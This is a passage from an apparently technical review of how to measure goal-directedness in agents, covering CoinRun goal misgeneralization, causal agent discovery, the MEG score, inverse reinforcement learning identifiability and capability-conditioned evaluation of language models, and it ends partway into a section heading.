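An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but that would not show what its goal was. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) handles the same problem in other games by scoring each policy on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute. In levels where the two goals required different behavior, policies that did badly on the intended goal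 could still achieve the substitute, although training had never rewarded it directly.

The raw success rate in CoinRun can overstate how well an agent pursues the coin, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a simple policy that moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 percent.

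With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. But comparing the agent with a random policy can't separate skill from a slight interest in the coin, because the random policy has neither. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their trained agent with a hypothetical one that ignores the coin completely and runs into it only by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often, even when it had trained only with coins at the end, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behavior.

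Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the goal. Their algorithm explored 50 altered levels without receiving any reward and produced two hypotheses, that the original reward was for reaching the end or that it was for getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected 65.42 percent of coins. This rose to 71.70 percent with further training after a person chose between the hypotheses. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

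"Going right" could describe several goals, so Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but theirs kept going right all 114 times it got there. The network also had a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The agent's movements and the critic's estimates therefore pointed to two different goals, neither of them the coin.

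In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. If the proportions had stayed the same, an observer could not have told whether the agent wanted keys to open chests or for their own sake.

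More varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level could cope with coins placed anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's usual corner until the region where the cheese might appear was quite large.

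They also checked their interpretation with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. In a 20-by-20 grid, they scripted a policy that always walked to the goal's old location. Its negative log-likelihood was 14.1 nats under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so it counted as an agent even though it missed the real goal. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere scored 72 and 69, which slightly favors a device. The measure can distinguish a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that moves at random once off its memorized route, provided that the wrong goal is among the candidates.

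### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A company is an agent because it would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

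They also use the rock to object to Orseau and colleagues, whose method looks only at what a system actually does and so might mistake a rock that happens to behave perfectly for an agent. They add that the method can infer little when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no goal can describe such a policy more briefly than the policy itself. But even a policy this simple can adapt when the environment changes.

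To state the definition precisely, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for every ordinary variable in a causal diagram. The ordinary variable records what happens on one occasion, and the mechanism variable sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability *p* = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. Unlike the mouse in the corridor, this one can't see the cheese before it moves.

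The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The corresponding mechanisms are its decision rule, the slipperiness *p* and the placement of the cheese *q*. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The advantage of choosing right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which changes sign whenever either *p* or *q* crosses one half.

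| Probability of ending up on the chosen side (*p*) | Probability that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Suppose the experimenter makes each change last for many trials so the mouse can learn about it. If the mouse's decision rule then follows the last column, the experimenter draws arrows from both *p* and *q* to the decision rule. For a mouse that always goes right, the experimenter would draw neither arrow.

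These arrows don't yet show what the mouse wants, since it responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting links. If the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese stops adapting to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so there is no such link to cut, and the mouse still adapts to the cheese's placement. It stops only if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule passes both checks, so the method labels the cheese a utility and the mouse's choice a decision.

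The discovery algorithm does this for every pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, varying one of the pair, and drawing an arrow if the other responds. It then makes the cuts to find which arrows between mechanisms mark something an agent values for its own sake. A second algorithm turns these arrows into a diagram with decisions and utilities grouped by agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the result is correct under five assumptions:

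- Every agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its utilities, and no two agents share the same utility.
- Agents choose optimally after every change to the mechanisms, which means that they know about the change.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way. Otherwise a mouse on ice with *p* = 0.5, for which both choices are equally good, might switch for no reason and create a false arrow.
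- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of something further along in the diagram.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The first item simplifies a more technical condition on the graph, but two of the paper's examples show why the condition matters. The algorithm identifies a person and a robot assistant with the same utility as a single agent. If each of two agents can affect only the other's utility, the algorithm may label one agent's decision as chance.

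The choice of variables matters too, as it does for MEG. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the diagram, position is not a means to any later variable, so the algorithm labels position a utility.

The method can still reveal mistakes in a hand-drawn diagram. To discourage a content recommender from changing its users' opinions, researchers had proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Their diagram suggested that the recommender would then have no incentive to influence anyone. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually learns from past users' clicks. If people had responded differently to recommendations, the model would predict different clicks, and the recommender would learn a different policy. Kenton and colleagues take this adaptation to how people's opinions change as a sign of goal-directed influence.

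### From a verdict to a score

MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG partly as an improvement on this method. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. Their most serious objection is that nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example of a mouse in a corridor, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds no agent. If one relabels some variables as mechanisms, the algorithm finds an agent, although the mouse and the corridor are the same. MEG gives the same score under both labelings.

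Kenton and colleagues offer a practical way to distinguish changes to a mechanism from changes to an ordinary variable. A change to a mechanism lasts for many episodes, so the system can learn about it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects one episode after learning has settled. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when an episode begins, but less well for an animal in the wild or any system that never stops learning.

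MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. It draws an arrow whenever a decision rule changes at all, so a mouse whose chance of going right drops from 0.90 to 0.89 gets the same arrow as one whose chance drops to 0.10. They also consider the method theoretical. The mouse on ice has six variables, counting mechanisms. Even if each could take only two values, checking whether one variable responds to the others would mean testing up to 32 combinations of the other five, or up to 192 tests for all six variables. The mouse would have to relearn its task for many of these tests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient procedures exist, but the mouse would still need time to learn.

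Unlike the causal approach, MEG scores a policy only in the environments where the measurer observes it. The mouse that always walks right therefore gets the full 0.69 nats for cheese-seeking if the cheese is always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that a true goal would still predict behavior after the environment changes, while a spurious one would not. Running MEG on altered environments might therefore reveal the difference, but they leave this to future work.

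Scoring each environment separately would not be enough. If the cheese is always on the left, the right-walker never gets it, and unsigned MEG again gives it 0.69, this time as a perfect cheese-avoider. The best-fitting β changes from plus infinity to minus infinity. Fitting a single β to both environments, weighted equally, reproduces the original corridor and its correct score of 0. So an extension of MEG would have to hold the goal and the level of competence fixed while the environment changes, or at least keep β from changing sign.

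### Hidden changes, visible changes and retraining

"Changing the environment" can mean three different tests, and a system may pass one and fail another.

| Test | Can the system observe the change? | Can its policy change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden change | no | no | a floor starts to carry the mouse backward |
| visible change | yes | no | the coin appears in the middle of the screen |
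| retraining | it learns about it | yes | the network trains again with coins in random places |

After a hidden change, a fixed policy takes the same actions as before, and only their results differ. A mouse that wants the cheese and doesn't know about the floor will walk toward the cheese and miss it every time. If the measurer computes MEG with the new floor in the diagram, the mouse gets 0.69 nats, or −0.69 with a sign, exactly like a mouse that hates cheese. Yet its only fault is a false belief. A hidden change therefore reveals what a policy takes for granted, and failure is no evidence that the system lacks the goal. (Over several steps, the change may not stay hidden, because the mouse can see that it is moving the wrong way.)

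A visible change tests which features of the situation influence the system's actions. The CoinRun agent could see the moved coin and ran past it, which is good evidence that the coin had little influence on its route. But the agent might not have recognized a coin away from its usual wall, so a failure can also result from poor perception. Success doesn't prove that the system considers the consequences of its actions either, because the mouse with two fixed rules passes as easily as the one that plans.

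Retraining tests the policy together with the process that produced it. A CoinRun network trained with coins in random places learns to collect them, so the training process adapts to the change, but a finished network that runs to the right does not. Kenton and colleagues accept that, under their definition, the training process is an agent and the fixed policy it produces generally isn't. Similarly, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would make a cold room colder, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

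The conclusion that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them seems right. It also means that we can't tell from retraining results what a finished network will do when its environment changes. The visible change is a more informative test of that.

Before the devaluation test, the rats learned something new about the food but had no new practice with the lever. A rat with only a fixed response to the lever would therefore have pressed it as before. This makes devaluation stronger evidence of a goal than either a visible change or retraining alone.

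### Goals out of reach

A system can pursue a goal that it never reaches, which was a problem for an older attempt to define goals by behavior. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes a family of theories from the middle of the twentieth century that count a system as directed at an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances on the way. A falcon hunting its prey and a heat-seeking missile both fit this description. But a missile that overshoots its target every time does not, though it seems to have the same goal.

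The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's behavior fits waiting for a bird just as well as it fits trying to catch a mouse, which is how we would like to describe it.

MEG has the same problem. Suppose the cat can wait or leave, and waiting catches a mouse if one appears. If no mouse ever appears, the cat can't affect the outcome, so its MEG for catching mice is 0. If a mouse appears even once in a thousand times, waiting is the only optimal choice, and a cat that always waits scores 0.69, the maximum. It doesn't matter how rare mice are, because MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the utility. A small counterfactual change can therefore raise the score from 0 to the maximum.

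Philosophers have given a similar answer. Tugby traces it to Andrew Woodfield, who considered it in 1976 on behalf of theories he did not hold. On this view, the cat's goal is a mouse because the cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared. This seems the most natural solution, and it lets a system have a goal that it never achieves.

However, this definition runs into counterexamples, which Tugby compares with those that philosophers have raised about dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then abandon the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse now. Requiring that the cat's psychology stay the same for long enough fixes this case, but not cases where the interference doesn't change the animal's psychology, such as when strange shadows make a hunting bird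 miss its prey.

Counterfactual tests can also indicate goals that aren't there. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there for cream. Replacing the rare mouse with a rare bowl of cream in the calculation above still gives 0.69. An experimenter could offer the cat two holes, one that sometimes produces mice and one that sometimes produces cream, and see which it watches. This would show which it prefers, but it might still have been waiting for the other one yesterday.

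Woodfield's formulation excludes obstacles, but obstacles are hard to define. A complete list would be endless, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the formulation amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby thinks it worth considering that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, and that this property explains the counterfactuals rather than consisting in them.

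These objections are a bigger problem for a definition than for an experiment. An experimenter who suspects that the salmon is distracting the cat can remove the salmon, just as Adams and Dickinson used a control group to rule out the effects of illness. The result is still only evidence, and a new rival explanation may require another test.

Tugby mentions David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This is close to what a measurer does. On this view, the cat can have the disposition even if a plate of salmon would occasionally stop it from responding. But someone has to decide which cases are relevant and how much weight each one gets.

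## How much does the score depend on which environments are tested?

Anyone who scores a system for goal-directedness has to decide which environments to count and how much weight to give each. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a single environment distribution. They left the extension to altered environments for future work, and nobody seems to have published it, but much of its behavior follows from the existing definition.

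### Several environments in one diagram

A single causal influence diagram can represent any number of environments. The measurer adds a variable *E* for the system's environment and draws an arrow from *E* to every variable that works differently across environments. The probabilities of *E*'s values are then the environment distribution, and the definition of MEG applies unchanged.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of a change that *E* could represent. A system receives temperature measurements with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. In weather reports from hotter countries, the mean is 20°C and the standard deviation is 4°C. The paper treats this shift as an intervention that gives one variable a new probability table. With *E* in the diagram, the two groups of countries become two values of *E*, each of which selects one of the tables.

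The measurer must also decide whether to draw an arrow from *E* to the system's decision, which would mean the system can tell which environment it is in. Suppose the corridor floor is normal in 90 percent of trials and carries the mouse backward in the rest. The mouse always walks toward the cheese, so it gets the cheese 90 percent of the time. Without the arrow, no policy could do better, so the mouse scores the full 0.69 nats. With the arrow, it could have turned around whenever the floor was moving, so it scores 0.37, like any other mouse that succeeds in 90 percent of trials.

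### One habit, many scores

MacDermott and colleagues don't work out the next example, but the scores follow from their definition. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*, and the mouse always walks right. It gets the cheese with probability *q*, so its expected utility is 2*q* − 1. The most random policy with that expected utility goes to the cheese with probability *q*, whichever side it is on. This policy gives the mouse's actual move a probability of *q* when the cheese is on the right and 1 − *q* when it is on the left. The score is therefore

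MEG = log 2 + *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*),

which is log 2 minus the entropy of the cheese's position.

| Probability that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Right-walker's MEG for cheese | Best-fitting β | Cheese-seeker's MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
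| 0.1 | 0.37 | −1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The right-walker's policy is the same in every row, but its score covers the whole possible range. Below *q* = 0.5 the score rises again because unsigned MEG scores the mouse as a cheese-avoider. If the candidate goal is reaching the right-hand end, the results are reversed, with the right-walker scoring 0.69 throughout and the cheese-seeker's score varying with *q*. Someone who tests both goals will therefore pick the correct one for each mouse at any *q* strictly between 0 and 1, although at *q* = 0.99 the margin is only 0.06 nats.

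A measurer who runs too few trials may miss even that margin. The two mice behave differently only when the cheese is on the left. At *q* = 0.99, the measurer needs 299 trials for a 95 percent chance of at least one with the cheese on the left. At *q* = 0.9, 29 trials are enough, and at *q* = 0.5 only 5.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly notes that only some levels of a game distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. The main concern is a system for which these levels are very rare in training but make up almost all of deployment. For the right-walker, this would be a change from *q* = 0.99 to *q* = 0.01. Its MEG for cheese is 0.64 at both values, while β goes from 2.30 to −2.30. An unchanged score therefore doesn't guarantee that the same goal explains the behavior in both training and deployment.

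### One fit or several?

When the cheese is always on the right in one environment and always on the left in another, the right-walker scores 0.69 if each environment has its own β and 0 if both environments share one.

Separate fits can never give a lower average than a single fit. Write *w*_e for the weight of environment *e*, and A_e(β) for how much better than chance the goal predicts the system's behavior there. Then

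Σ_e *w*_e × max_β A_e(β) ≥ max_β Σ_e *w*_e × A_e(β),

because using the same β everywhere is one of the options open to someone who fits each environment separately. For the right-walker, the difference between the two sides is the entropy of the cheese's position. The same inequality holds for goals. A measurer who picks a new goal for each environment can explain almost anything, which is what testing several environments was supposed to prevent.

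Using a single β also has a drawback, since a system's abilities may differ between environments. For example, a mouse with poor night vision might go to the cheese every time in a lit corridor but only 60 percent of the time in a dark one. The table compares this mouse with the right-walker under five rules. Rules that take an average give equal weight to the two environments in each column. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 under all five rules.

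| Rule | Right-walker, cheese always right or always left | Mouse with poor night vision, light or dark |
|---|---|---|
| separate fits, average | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| separate fits with β never negative, average | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| separate fits, average of signed scores | 0 | 0.36 |
| one β, average | 0 | 0.19 |
| one β, worst environment | 0 | 0.02 |

If β can't be negative, a mouse that always walks right and ignores the cheese scores almost the same as one that can't see the cheese in the dark. Averaging the signed scores separates them better, but the result still depends on how the environments are weighted. When the cheese is on the right in 90 percent of trials, the mouse that ignores it has an average signed score of 0.55, well above the other mouse's 0.36.

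An agent's ability often differs between environments. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested did worse on larger and denser grids, and its distance from the goal had a significant effect only on the larger ones. A single β fitted to all those grids would predict too many mistakes on the easy ones and too few on the hard ones. The measurer could let β depend on grid size, but should choose how before looking at the behavior.

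A stricter test is to fit the goal and β in one environment and score their predictions in another. If the measurer fits β to a mouse at *q* = 0.9 and uses it to predict the same mouse at *q* = 0.1, the predictions are 1.39 nats worse than chance for the right-walker but still 0.69 nats better than chance for the cheese-seeker. This test comes closest to the one MacDermott and colleagues suggest for telling true goals from spurious ones.

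### Averages, worst cases and simplicity

An average score mostly reflects the common environments. Using the agent's lowest score across the environments removes the need for weights, because the result depends only on which environments are on the list. The right-walker scores 0 if the list includes one corridor with the cheese on the left and one with it on the right, no matter how rare either is.

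But a worst-case score can fall to 0 because of the environment rather than the system. If the list includes an empty corridor, no mouse can affect whether it gets cheese there, so every mouse scores 0 overall. Minimax regret avoids this problem. Regret is the shortfall from the best result that any policy could get in an environment, and minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Every mouse has a regret of 0 in an empty corridor. With utilities of +1 and −1, the right-walker has a regret of 2 when the cheese is on the left, and the mouse with poor night vision has a regret of 0.8 in the dark. Regret measures performance rather than predictability, so it would have to supplement MEG rather than replace it. It also still penalizes poor eyesight unless the measurer compares the mouse with others that see equally badly.

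A third possibility is to give simpler environments more weight, much as Orseau and colleagues give more weight to shorter programs. An environment whose description takes *n* bits would get a weight proportional to 2^−*n*. If the descriptions "cheese always on the right" and "cheese always on the left" are equally long, the two environments get equal weights and the right-walker scores 0. In a language that can express "right" in three fewer bits than "left", the weights are 8 to 1 and the score is 0.34. We can't determine which language to use from anything about the mouse.

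Weighting environments by simplicity also tends to favor the wrong ones. A rule that puts the coin at the end of every CoinRun level is shorter than one that scatters coins at random, but the agent's goal became clear only when the coins were scattered. For a test of goals, it seems better to give more weight to environments in which the candidate goals predict different behavior, and to report the weighting along with the score.

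Reporting several numbers instead of one can also help. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* starts from a finite set of environments and treats a goal as a set of states to reach in each one. Every goal then gets four numbers:

- its complexity;
- its generalization, which is how often the system reaches the goal across the environments where it can be reached, less a correction for easy goals;
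- its efficiency, which is the number of steps an optimal policy would need divided by the number the system took;
- its explainability, which is how well the behavior of a reasonably competent pursuer of the goal predicts the system's actions.

A further number gives the predictive success of a simple mechanical model, for comparison.

In the five-square corridor, the mouse starts in the middle, and the cheese is at the right end in one environment and the left end in the other. The right-walker reaches the cheese only when it is on the right, and then takes the shortest route. Another mouse always goes to the right end first and then back to the left until it finds the cheese. It reaches the cheese in both environments, but takes six steps instead of two when the cheese is on the left. Its efficiency is therefore 1 in one environment and ⅓ in the other, or ⅔ on average. A single score would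 not show that the first mouse fails to reach the cheese in one environment, while the second reaches it by a longer route than necessary.

These statistics still depend on which environments are tested. Generalization is an average over the chosen set, so adding more corridors with the cheese on the right would raise the right-walker's average. The post also doesn't specify how to set the correction for easy goals. Calling the statistics "sufficient" implies that nothing else about the behavior matters to goal-directedness, but the post gives no argument for this claim.

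### One different step

A system's actions also affect which situations it encounters. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they act differently in the starting state and then spend their time in different regions.

Suppose a building has an east wing and a west wing, each containing twenty two-way choices with a piece of cheese on one side. Two mice have the same policy everywhere except at the entrance. In the east wing, both always go to the cheese, and in the west wing, both choose at random with equal probability. The first mouse turns east at the entrance and scores 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.86 nats for getting cheese, while the second turns west and scores 0. The turn itself adds nothing to the score because both wings contain the same amount of cheese. Adding more choices to each wing would increase the difference without limit.

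Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. The scores correctly predict that, when left alone, one mouse will pursue cheese and the other will wander. But they are badly misleading as a description of the mice's dispositions, because each mouse would behave exactly as the other does if it were moved to the other wing.

The measurer can remove the difference by choosing the starting places. If each mouse starts half its runs in each wing, it gets the cheese in 75 percent of its choices, and both mice score 2.62 nats with a single β. But this gives half the weight to a wing that the first mouse never enters on its own. A trained system may never have learned what to do in such places, so its behavior there may reflect gaps in its training more than its goal. It seems sensible to report both scores, one for the situations the system reaches on its own and one for a fixed set of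 starting points.

### Which environments would expose a habit?

A fixed habit can look like the pursuit of a goal in a badly chosen environment, but this is very unlikely in a randomly chosen one. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider decision processes with *n* states and *m* actions, and draw the transition probabilities uniformly at random. They prove that, for any reward function that isn't the same in every state, each of the *m*^*n* deterministic policies that depend only on the current state is optimal in an equal share of these environments. With nine states and two actions there are 512 such policies, so a given habit is optimal in only about 0.2 percent of environments.

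The proof works by swapping the labels on the actions. We start with an environment in which policy A is best and, in each state where policies A and B choose different actions, exchange the effects of those two actions. Policy B now produces exactly the results that policy A produced before, so B is best in the new environment. Every environment that favors A is therefore paired with one that favors B.

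Harwood and colleagues note that the result holds for any environment distribution that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, not just a uniform one. A measurer can build such a distribution from one nine-square corridor by adding versions in which the floor reverses the mouse's steps in some squares. There are 512 versions, one for each set of reversed squares. If the goal is to reach the right-hand end and stay there, each fixed rule for choosing a step from the current square is perfect in exactly one version.

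A mouse that wants to reach the right-hand end would also fail most of these tests unless the measurer marked the reversed squares or gave it time to learn them. Optimal performance is also a higher bar than a positive score, so a habit may still look somewhat goal-directed in many of the versions. (Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a result in the other direction. From the choices of an agent that does nearly as well as possible at many goals, an observer can estimate the probabilities that govern its environment.)

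### Designing environments to identify a goal

If we assume that an agent has a goal, a few well-chosen environments can reveal it. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behavior fails to identify a reward function. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, so they lead to the same optimal behavior in every environment. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity superficial. Other reward functions lead to the same behavior in the environment tested but different behavior elsewhere, so further experiments can tell them apart.

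In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest route to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from square *y*, which lies on some of the shortest routes. A second arrangement of walls shows that it values *y* too. A third shows that it prefers *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven, which gives an idea of how much it values each.

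Their first method assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. It has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each state of a pair, one action stays put and the other moves to its partner, so the agent's choice reveals which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, and the winners go on to the next round. This finds the best state, and a similar contest finds the worst.
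2. In every remaining state, the agent can stay where it is or accept a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the best state, the current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from worst to best.

With 64 states, each of the two contests takes six environments. The gambles take six more and determine every value to within 0.01, so eighteen environments are enough. Doubling the number of states adds only one environment to each contest.

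The assumptions are strong, however. The agent must choose optimally, understand each new environment and keep the same reward function throughout, and the experimenter must see its action in every state. The method also can't establish whether the agent has a goal at all, because an agent that is indifferent between all states could behave in any way. If a mouse made every choice at random, the procedure would still return a value for each state. Repeating some of the choices would reveal the randomness, and a score like MEG is useful for this.

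Most experimenters can't make an action lead anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After each maze, their method kept every reward function consistent with the behavior so far. It then chose, from a sample of ten new mazes, the one expected to rule out the most reward functions if the agent's behavior were as uninformative as possible.

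| Choice of mazes | Largest error in any square's value |
|---|---|
| one maze, best result | above 5 |
| 25 random mazes, better of two ways of drawing them | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen to be informative | 0.27 |

The random mazes' error of 0.97 is barely better than the error of 1 that would result from finding the large reward and missing all five small ones. The method that chose its mazes reached the same error with only 16 and was still improving after 25. Adding more environments is therefore not enough if they all tend to test the same thing. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continues this line of work and notes that seeing how an agent acts in the same state under different dynamics can be crucial for telling candidate rewards apart.

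Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying a soft-optimal agent's reward function from two environments was difficult to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that can be checked by computing only the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its linearly independent rows. The experimenter builds this matrix from the transition probabilities and the agents' discount factors, which set how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one.

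Experimenters can sometimes vary the discount factor instead of the layout. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms and can either stay where it is or change rooms. If it acts once with a low discount factor and once with a high one, and its preferences stay the same, the two policies identify its reward function up to a constant. Comparing them distinguishes a mouse that enjoys changing rooms from one that changes rooms for what comes afterward.

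Rolland and colleagues prove, however, that no number of environments can fully identify the reward function if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, such as the weather. The position of the cheese in the corridor is one example. The mouse may be happier on days when the cheese is on the right, but no choice it makes could reveal that. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the mouse's behavior, because such a preference never affects its choices. A more practical problem is that the experimenter may have to estimate the transition probabilities, and even small errors can change the rank.

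### Predicting what a system will do somewhere new

The methods for identifying goals assume that the agent understands its environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the goal is known and ask how far an observer can predict a system whose beliefs are uncertain. They assume that the system knows the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment and that it chooses the best decision according to its own model of the world. Two such models can make identical predictions about the training environment but different predictions about a new one.

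Suppose the new environment fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z*, and outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0). Let the gap be the chance of a good outcome that the system expects from decision *d* in the new environment, minus the chance it expects from decision *d\**. Where the system has no further information about its situation, the smallest possible gap is

P_d(*Z* = *z*, good) + P_d\*(*Z* = *z*, bad) − 1.

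The first term is how often *z* and a good outcome occur together in training when the system chooses *d*. The second is how often *z* and a bad outcome occur together when it chooses *d\**. If the total is above zero, every model consistent with training favors *d*, so the observer can rule out *d\**.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and among them treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time. The AI will now see patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The other 60 percent of patients never had that blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how they would respond if a drug gave it to them. In one model consistent with the data, B would work for 80 percent of the new patients and A for 20 percent. In another,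 B would work for 40 percent and A for 80 percent, which gives the smallest possible gap in favor of B, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Because the observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

A mouse wants cheese, which is on the right with probability *q* in training and always on the right afterward. When the cheese is on the right, going right always succeeds and going left always fails, so the smallest possible advantage of going right is *q* + *q* − 1 = 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.9 this is 0.8, and the mouse will certainly go right. At *q* = 0.4 it is −0.2, and the mouse could go either way. The bound is this cautious because the mouse might believe that on days when the cheese is on the left, a rival waits at the right-hand end and would take any cheese that appeared there. Training could not test this belief, because going right on those days never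 got the mouse any cheese. An observer who could rule out such hidden causes could predict more.

Experience in several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs, and Bellot and colleagues prove a tighter bound for systems with that experience. They also prove that if a system learns only that some variable will work differently, and not how, its past behavior can't rule out any decision. Small errors in the system's beliefs widen the range. In the medical example, allowing a modest difference between the AI's beliefs and the true probabilities in training lowers the smallest gap in favor of B from −0.4 to −0.55.

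The bound also requires the observer to see how much utility the system gets. If the medical AI pursues something related to the patients' recovery but not identical to it, the bounds become wider, and if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds give no information. This seriously limits their use for measuring goal-directedness, because the goal is usually unknown. When beliefs are unknown too, different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behavior. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese and believe that the floor will carry it backward. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to control what the mouse believes as well as where the cheese is, for example by letting it explore the floor before any cheese appears.

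## What have such measures found in language models?

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. We could assume how reliable the nose was for the mouse that finds cheese by smell, but researchers have to measure a language model's ability.

### Comparing a model with its own ability

Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Their capability-conditioned goal-directedness is

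(achieved − random) / (possible − random),

where "achieved" is the model's average performance, "random" is the average for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and "possible" is the best average that any policy with the model's own abilities could reach.

Suppose random play earns 10 points, a model earns 14, and the model would earn 15 if it fully used its abilities. Its score is (14 − 10) / (15 − 10) = 0.8. If a perfect player would earn 20, the model has come only 40 percent of the way from chance to perfection, but it could have earned only one of the six missing points. A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it does the task badly. A score above 1 means the measurer has underestimated the model's abilities.

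The 15 is the difficult number to get because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues choose tasks that break into parts, test the model on each part separately, and use the results to calculate how well it should do on the whole task. Each separate test is a counterfactual environment in which the model needs the same skill but has nothing else to do.

### Measuring blocks

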